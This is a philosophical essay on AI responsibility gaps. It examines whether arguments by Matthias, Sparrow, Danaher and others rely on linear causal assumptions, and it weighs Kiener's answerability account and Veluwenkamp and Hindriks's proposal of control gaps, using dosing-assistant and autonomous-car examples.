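Champagne answers that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne argues that responsibility is good because it lets us direct blame and discourage harm, so its absence must be bad. Königs anticipated this reply and said that if gaps are problematic by definition, he would deny that they exist. Champagne would welcome that as more consistent, but it does not settle their disagreement about incentives. Champagne's stronger point is that makers have little reason to take care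 if they can always cite the machine's independence. This is a good reason not to accept that excuse too easily, but Königs does not accept the excuse either.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two other purposes of holding people responsible. One is prevention, which may need only a programmer who can correct the system. The other is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can do even if no one is punished. The funeral is a weak answer to Sparrow, who thinks relatives are owed the reasons for a death, because it cannot explain why the person died.

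In later work that Da Silva describes, Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome, because when every option will harm someone, people may do better to leave the choice to a machine that feels no anguish about it. For example, a hospital might let an AI system decide which of two patients gets its last intensive-care bed. That could spare the doctors a terrible choice, but the family of the patient who didn't get the bed would still have good reason to ask the hospital why it handed the choice over.

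## Whether the argument assumes a linear causal chain

One objection to the responsibility-gap arguments is that they assume a harm results from a linear chain, in which each event has one relevant cause and one relevant effect. The developer builds the assistant, the assistant recommends a dose, the nurse approves it, and the patient is injured. Someone looking for a culprit along this chain can rule out each candidate in turn and conclude that there is a responsibility gap. They might reach a different conclusion if many causes combined to produce the overdose.

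"Linear" can mean at least four things, and people can accept some of these assumptions without the others:

- Single cause: each event has only one cause that matters.
- Relief: when a later agent acts, people who acted earlier stop being responsible for the result.
- Fixed total: a harm comes with a set amount of responsibility, so more for one person means less for another.
- Control alone: a person is responsible only if that person, considered apart from everyone else, had enough control over the outcome.

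Only the single-cause assumption is about the structure of the causal history. The other three are about responsibility, and someone who draws a detailed causal network can still accept all three. An engineer could diagram forty causes of the overdose and still say that the nurse's approval excuses the developer.

### What each version assumes

For each version of the argument, the table gives the wording that comes closest to making each assumption. The wording for the version about groups comes from *Artificial agents* by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), who reject that version.

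| Version | Single cause | Relief | Fixed total | Control alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No: users and surroundings also shape the machine | Partly: the designer "gradually transfers this control to the machine itself" | Of influence, not responsibility: the surroundings gain it "in the same degree" as the maker loses it | Yes: "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" |
| Sparrow | No: orders "obviously influence" the weapon | Yes: "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions" | Hinted at: "the responsibility is assumed by those who decide to send the weapon" | Yes: "outcomes that they could neither control nor predict" |
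| Danaher | No: "large teams of programmers and designers" | Yes: autonomy may "break the link" | Partly: blame should cover "the full gravity of the moral harm" | Yes: "none of whom have individual control" |
| Groups | No: "an accumulation of infelicities too insignificant to warrant blame" | No | Often: "a shortfall in responsibility or blame" | Yes: the members' responsibilities "are all defeated" |

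None of the four versions of the argument assumes that a harm has a single cause, so pointing out that AI harms have many causes doesn't refute any of them. However, all four involve assessing each person's control or excuses separately.

Matthias comes closest to describing a linear chain when he says control passes from the maker to the operator and then to the machine. But more than one party can have control at the same time. In a driving-school car with two brake pedals, the instructor and the learner can each stop the car, and neither has less control because of the other. In the original dosing case, the developer could have prevented the overdose by testing the conversion, and the nurse could have prevented it by rejecting the dose.

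The control-alone assumption is harmless if it means only that blame is personal, so nobody deserves it for someone else's failing, but doubtful if it means that an inquiry can ignore what people could have done together. Suppose that in the learning version of the dosing case, the developer knows which pattern in the assistant's records would show that it was learning errors, but only the hospital can see the records. Neither could have noticed the problem alone, but a phone call between them would have revealed it.

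Investigators who test each party's conduct separately would never ask whether one of them should have made that call. If a careful developer would have asked for the records, this developer is to blame for not asking. If neither party had reason to compare notes, neither is to blame. Considering the parties together can therefore reveal faults that separate tests miss, but it can't create a fault where everyone behaved well.

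### Abundance instead of a gap

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2025) makes the best case that these assumptions create the appearance of a gap. He argues that harms from AI leave too many responsible people, not too few, which he calls "responsibility abundance". His account doesn't rely on relief, a fixed total, or any test of control, although he doesn't attack linearity by name and even refers to "the chain that led to the accident".

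Kiener treats responsibility as answerability, not blameworthiness. Two conditions are together enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

1. The causation clause: the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The obligation clause: the person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Neither clause mentions fault, which is why Kiener calls this answerability "strict". His model case, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child in an accident despite driving carefully. The driver owes the parents an answer, though it may be as short as saying that he took every care and could not have stopped. Under strict answerability, unlike strict liability in law, the driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

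Many philosophers would say that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener replies with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason to do something remains after a person fails to do it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver was supposed to avoid hitting anyone, and having failed, he can at least face the family. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would insult the family he had already harmed.

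Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. Someone could agree that the driver must speak to the parents but call this a duty of respect rather than responsibility for the death. The label matters less than whether the same duty exists when an AI system causes the harm.

### Carol and Dan

Kiener imagines a crash involving an autonomous car. Carol is an engineer who worked on the car's software, and Dan is its user or owner.

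| Structure | Carol's part | Dan's part | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | An unexpected anomaly in her system makes the car accelerate, which is enough to cause the crash | His settings also make it accelerate, which is also enough | Both |
| Pre-emption | Her backup system would have malfunctioned and made the car accelerate | A glitch in his settings makes it accelerate first | Dan |
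| Joint causation | Her software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up | His new fuel-saving tyres grip badly on wet roads | Both |

Kiener, following Zimmerman, holds that each person in the overdetermined crash can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Adding a third sufficient cause would give the victim's family another person to question, but it would not excuse Carol or Dan.

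Under joint causation, Carol and Dan each only contributed to the death. Kiener accuses Bernstein of confusing "partly causing an outcome" with "causing part of an outcome". A death has no separate parts for Carol and Dan to answer for, so each must answer for the whole. Answerability is all or nothing, though how much each contributed can affect how strong their obligation to answer is and whom the family should approach first.

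The pre-emption case is less convincing. Kiener thinks Carol can deny having caused the crash. But her backup was supposed to intervene if other systems failed, and it did nothing when Dan's settings went wrong. If an investigator lists that failure as an event, Carol may have contributed to the crash. Kiener sets omissions aside, which is a serious limitation for an account of AI accidents, because many involve a safeguard that did not work.

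The obligation clause limits how far blame extends. The company that supplied electricity to the hospital contributed to the overdose but had no obligation to guard against dosing errors, so it is not to blame. Engineers, testers, safety consultants, executives and users usually do have such obligations, which vary by role.

However, the clause may cover too many people. When the assistant learned the wrong dose from ten thousand nurses' approvals, each nurse contributed only slightly, but each had an obligation to guard against overdoses. It would be odd if all of them owed this patient an answer. Kiener could reply that each nurse's obligation covers only their own patients, but then the result depends on how broadly we describe the obligation, much as foreseeability in law depends on how broadly we describe the harm.

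### Too many people to question

Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma, because nobody can demand answers from everyone who contributed, and singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

The number of people who must answer depends on how an inquiry groups them and how far back it goes, so it is also a cut-point problem. A patient can easily question a developer, a hospital and a nurse, but there may be hundreds to question if every engineer, tester and manager counts separately. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Kiener (2023) counted collectives among the responsible, so a company could answer for its staff. That makes the task feasible, but it may also let an engineer who knows exactly what went wrong leave the answering to a press office.

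The worry about injustice also seems weaker when people are asked for answers than when they are blamed. An inquiry that questions five of a hospital's fifty staff does not wrong those five if they are the ones who know most. Kiener suggests that people might first approach those with the greatest responsibility. This gives another reason for choosing some people over others, but it requires comparing their contributions, which people can measure in conflicting ways.

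Another solution is for somebody to volunteer. Kiener argues that a person who takes responsibility gives others permission to demand answers from them, so nobody has singled them out unfairly. Critics of similar earlier proposals objected that people can't create responsibility just by claiming it. If Kiener is right, volunteers don't need to create it, because they were answerable all along. This works best when the volunteer has real power, since a junior engineer who "takes responsibility" because a manager expects it has not made the choice of whom to hold responsible fair.

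### When everyone took care

None of this gives the patient anyone to blame. Suppose that in the learning version the developer tested the assistant thoroughly, the hospital monitored it, and the nurse checked the dose as well as anyone could, but the assistant still learned an error from an unforeseeable combination of records. We could draw the history as a network of causes leading to the overdose, but adding more causes to the network would not show that anyone was at fault.

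The best argument that linearity does not create the gap is that a harm with one cause leaves no gap if the person who caused it was careless, while a harm with three hundred causes may leave one if everybody was careful. This argument does not depend on the doubtful assumptions that only one person can have control at a time, that people's blame can be added up, or that the machine relieves anyone of responsibility. It relies only on the ordinary view that people are not to blame for a harm that they took due care to avoid and could not have foreseen.

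Kiener's own example of the overdetermined crash supports it. Both Carol and Dan must answer for the death, but neither deserves blame for it, because Carol has tested the system rigorously and Dan doesn't know what his settings can do. Someone worried about missing blame can therefore accept everything Kiener says about the case and still be worried.

The crash in the fog is less clear. Dan bought the tyres to save fuel, and their poor grip on wet roads did not concern him because he trusted the car. A careful owner might have thought harder about the grip. If so, Dan is to blame in the ordinary way, and the case has no gap.

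### Whether answers are enough

Kiener anticipates this objection. A gap exists only when responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. Similarly, he thinks that if people had a fair and workable system for demanding answers, they might not also need blame. Answers could show respect for victims, maintain trust in technology and encourage care. Blame would still be appropriate when the answers revealed a fault, but investigators would not start out looking for fault.

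How well this works depends on why someone wants to assign responsibility. An officer who explains why the army used an autonomous weapon, what tests it had passed and what the risks were gives grieving relatives much of what Sparrow thinks they are owed. But an explanation can't replace a trial, and Sparrow also wants to know whom to try for a war crime.

Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, points out that if nobody understands how an AI system reached a conclusion, a human intermediary can explain why people used the system but can't justify the conclusion. The hospital could tell the patient why it bought the assistant, but not why the assistant chose that dose. Kiener accepts that an answer doesn't have to be a detailed explanation. Still, a patient who hears from the developer, the hospital and the nurse that each did their best may feel that nobody has answered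 the question.

*The Decision No One Authored* goes further, arguing that many people can have a traceable part in a decision without any of them being properly answerable for it, because none of them exercised judgement about the standards behind it. An AI system can write so fluently that a person who could have intervened accepts its output without having shaped any of it. Kiener would reply that the nurse must answer just for contributing to a harm that nurses have an obligation to prevent. That seems right for a nurse's decision to approve a dose, but it doesn't help if nobody decided how much risk was acceptable and the patient wants to know who did.

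The reply is also circular. Answerability can replace blame only if people have a fair and feasible way of demanding answers, and Kiener's dilemma is that they don't yet have one. Until they do, the reply shows only that blame might become unnecessary. Its more lasting contribution is that anyone who says a harmless-looking series of careful decisions leaves a gap must now explain what blame would add once the patient had received good answers. That explanation is hard to find for people who want to affirm the patient's worth or prevent another overdose. People who think serious harm calls for punishment can easily give one, but they then have to say whom they would punish when everyone was careful.

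### Agent enough to block responsibility

Separately, the relief assumption places conflicting requirements on the AI system. To relieve the people behind it of responsibility, the system must be enough of an agent for its acts to be its own. But there is a responsibility gap only if the system is not enough of an agent to bear responsibility for those acts.

Sparrow sees the tension and proposes a scale. At the bottom, a machine is only a cause, and whoever put it in place is responsible for the result. At the top, the machine is a full moral agent and is itself responsible. The region in between has fuzzy edges, and he also puts child soldiers there. Actions in this region "can no longer be attributed to those who set them in motion", but the actor isn't fully responsible either.

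The scale has to have two thresholds. Let *a* be a machine's degree of autonomy, *r* the degree at which its acts relieve the people behind it, and *b* the degree at which it can bear responsibility. This kind of gap exists only if

*r* ≤ *a* < *b*

If *r* equals *b*, no machine can fall between them. Sparrow comes close to making them equal when he says that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand". Hart and Honoré also leave no gap, since on their account only a responsible agent's act relieves an earlier wrongdoer of blame. Sparrow can keep *r* below *b* only if child soldiers relieve their commanders of blame, and most people would say they don't. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* similarly objects that his argument presupposes an incoherent idea of an autonomous weapon.

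The word "autonomy" makes the middle region look more plausible than it is. An AIhub article distinguishes the autonomy of machines from the autonomy that moral philosophers discuss, which is the capacity to act on principles one has reflectively endorsed. No current AI system has this capacity, according to the article. Danaher uses Thomas Hellström's thinner notion, which measures how much a machine can do by itself. By this measure, a landmine has a little autonomy, because it can detonate without anyone's help, and a self-driving car has much more. But nobody thinks a landmine relieves the soldier who buried it of blame. More autonomy of this kind doesn't obviously change that, unless it also makes the results harder to foresee.

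Some philosophers would escape the dilemma by placing machines at the top of the scale. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be morally responsible and blameworthy. Whether we would then have a reason to punish them depends on why we punish people. If the argument is right, there would be no responsibility gap for such robots, but it doesn't help with a prescribing assistant that can't be responsible for anything.

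Defenders of the gap do better to drop the idea of relief and talk only about control. A sandstorm can take control of a Mars rover away from its operator without being an agent. Matthias's argument needs only this loss of control, so the dilemma doesn't refute it. But the overdose then looks more like storm damage, which leaves no gap.

People might still expect someone to be responsible because, according to psychologists Danaher cites, humans are quick to see agents behind events, even where there are none. They may therefore react to a robot's malfunction as if someone had done it. This explains why people look for a culprit, but it doesn't show that there should be one. A better reason to distinguish the assistant from a storm is that people decided to install the assistant. The patient can reasonably ask them to explain that decision, but has reason to blame them only if it was a bad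 one.

### Many hands or one group

Llorca Albareda (2024) argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that AI does not create a new kind of gap, and that an AI system's gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agent the system is.

| What the AI system is | What the gap becomes |
|---|---|
| A moral agent that can be responsible | A question about responsible collective agency |
| A moral agent that can't be responsible | The problem of many hands |
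| Neither a moral agent nor responsible | The problem of many hands |

The bottom row fits the original dosing case well. Many people helped make the assistant, and it is hard to work out what each of them did and should have done. Calling this a responsibility gap suggests that an investigation would be hopeless, though it may just take a long time.

The middle row is harder to accept because it counts an agent that can't be responsible as one more contributor alongside the others. If blame had a fixed total, nobody would bear the machine's share, and this kind of gap does not arise among responsible people. The reduction therefore works only if we drop the assumption of a fixed total, since then there is no share to lose.

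Even then it doesn't cover every case. Suppose a hobbyist alone designs, builds and trains a robot that keeps learning, and uses it only at home. The hobbyist takes every reasonable precaution, but the robot learns an unforeseeable movement and injures a visitor. Matthias's argument applies just as well here, although only one person is involved and there is no organisation. Blame is hard to place because the robot's behaviour was unforeseeable.

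Llorca Albareda recognises that AI gives people new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and training criteria, and that the number and reach of AI systems give it wider effects than other technologies have. These differences may make unforeseeable harm more common, but they don't show that the hobbyist's accident differs in kind from the lorry driver's.

When no member of an organisation deserves much blame, the organisation itself may still be to blame. But a hospital that acted carefully isn't blameworthy merely because it is large. Considering an organisation as a whole can reveal a fault in how its members worked together, such as a failure to pass on warnings. If there was no such fault, the organisation has the same excuse as its staff.

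### Replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to abandon responsibility gaps altogether. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it, and they argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
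3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.
4. So blame can't be fitting when it is impossible to blame anyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not rule out every gap. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note, an artificial agent that was a moral agent could take the blame. Their definition mentions only humans, so the gap it describes is impossible only if nobody else is eligible to bear blame. The argument also does not apply to weaker definitions, which do not require blame to be both fitting and impossible. Da Silva's gap requires only that more responsibility *seems* warranted than anyone has, and Danaher's requires only that people want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

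Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's explanation of why people believe in gaps is more useful. One mistake is to assume that a bad outcome makes blame fitting, when it may have been an accident. Another is to stop looking for who is to blame too soon. They distinguish operators, who take part directly in what a system or organisation does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make it possible. In their example, a worker at an industrial plant is injured because safety officers and managers never put some crucial protections in place. The operators have an excuse, but the enablers are indirectly to blame. Likewise, someone who sabotages a car can be to blame for a crash that happens while someone else is driving.

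Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to treating AI systems like human adults. Sparrow supports his argument by saying that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would immediately be charged with a war crime. They reply that an artificial agent without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody would charge. The comparison removes one reason for expecting a culprit, though adults may still be to blame for what they let the child do.

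They propose control gaps in place of responsibility gaps. A moral agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Other systems can at best imitate this control. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, this means the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may not.

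Unlike a responsibility gap, a control gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an acceptable prescribing assistant makes at most one dangerous recommendation in ten thousand. If it drifts to one in fifty, it has a control gap even if nurses have so far caught every error. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that enablers have a duty to prevent or close such gaps, and suggest four ways to do it:

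- Make the system a genuine moral agent, which is not an option for today's assistants.
- Give people meaningful control, for example by giving nurses the time and information to reject a dose.
- Add safety barriers, such as a pump that can't deliver more than a set amount.
- Restrict where people may use the system, for example by keeping it away from medicines for which a small error is dangerous.

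None of these measures depends on a linear causal chain or on first deciding who would be to blame. All but one, which nobody can yet carry out, would also have protected the patient in the original dosing case.

But control gaps do not replace everything that people meant by responsibility gaps. A control gap in an artificial agent need not be due to a failure by its enablers, although Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say it will be. If the assistant drifted without leaving any sign that a careful developer or hospital could have found, it would pose an unacceptable risk even though nobody had failed in their duty. The original question of whether anyone is to blame would remain.

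The duty to close a control gap can also go unmet because several parties share it. Designers, manufacturers, regulators and local governments all count as enablers, and each may reasonably expect another to limit the risk. They may never have met, so the duty is effective only if someone assigns specific tasks to specific parties before the assistant reaches a ward.

### Which versions survive

Sparrow's version is weakened most if we reject linearity, because it depends heavily on relief. An autonomous weapon does not relieve the people who built and used it of blame just by choosing its own targets. If they took an unreasonable risk, they can be to blame for the deaths. If the risk was reasonable, the case resembles long-range artillery, which Sparrow accepts, more closely than he allows. He can still argue that some weapons are too unpredictable to use, but that argument is about risk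 and applies whether or not the weapon is an agent. He can also recast his point about grieving relatives as a demand that someone be in a position to answer them.

Danaher's version makes two claims. The first, that the small amounts of blame borne by members of a large team don't match a grave harm, fails without the assumption that the total blame is fixed. It also fits poorly with his own account of retribution, which says that people should suffer punishment "in proportion to their level of wrongdoing". If fifty programmers were each slightly careless, each deserves a mild response, and the severity of the harm doesn't justify any extra punishment. The second claim, that the punishment people want doesn't match the punishment anyone deserves, still stands however many causes the death had. Better public understanding might reduce this mismatch without making anyone more responsible.

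The version about groups fails if it relies on the members' blame adding up to too little, because that assumes a fixed total. It can be restated as the claim that someone seems more blameworthy than any member is, which requires no adding. Investigators can then ask whether the organisation itself or the people who designed its procedures were at fault. If neither is to blame, the feeling that someone must be more blameworthy may be wrong.

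Matthias's version withstands this objection best, but it covers fewer cases than he suggests. A maker who loses detailed control over a learning machine can still decide whether to release it, how to monitor it and when to withdraw it. Someone is to blame unless everyone made those decisions with due care and nobody could have foreseen the harm. In that case nobody is to blame, and redrawing the causal history as a network cannot change that. The patient can still ask the developer and the hospital why they thought the risk was worth taking, and may still have a claim to compensation.
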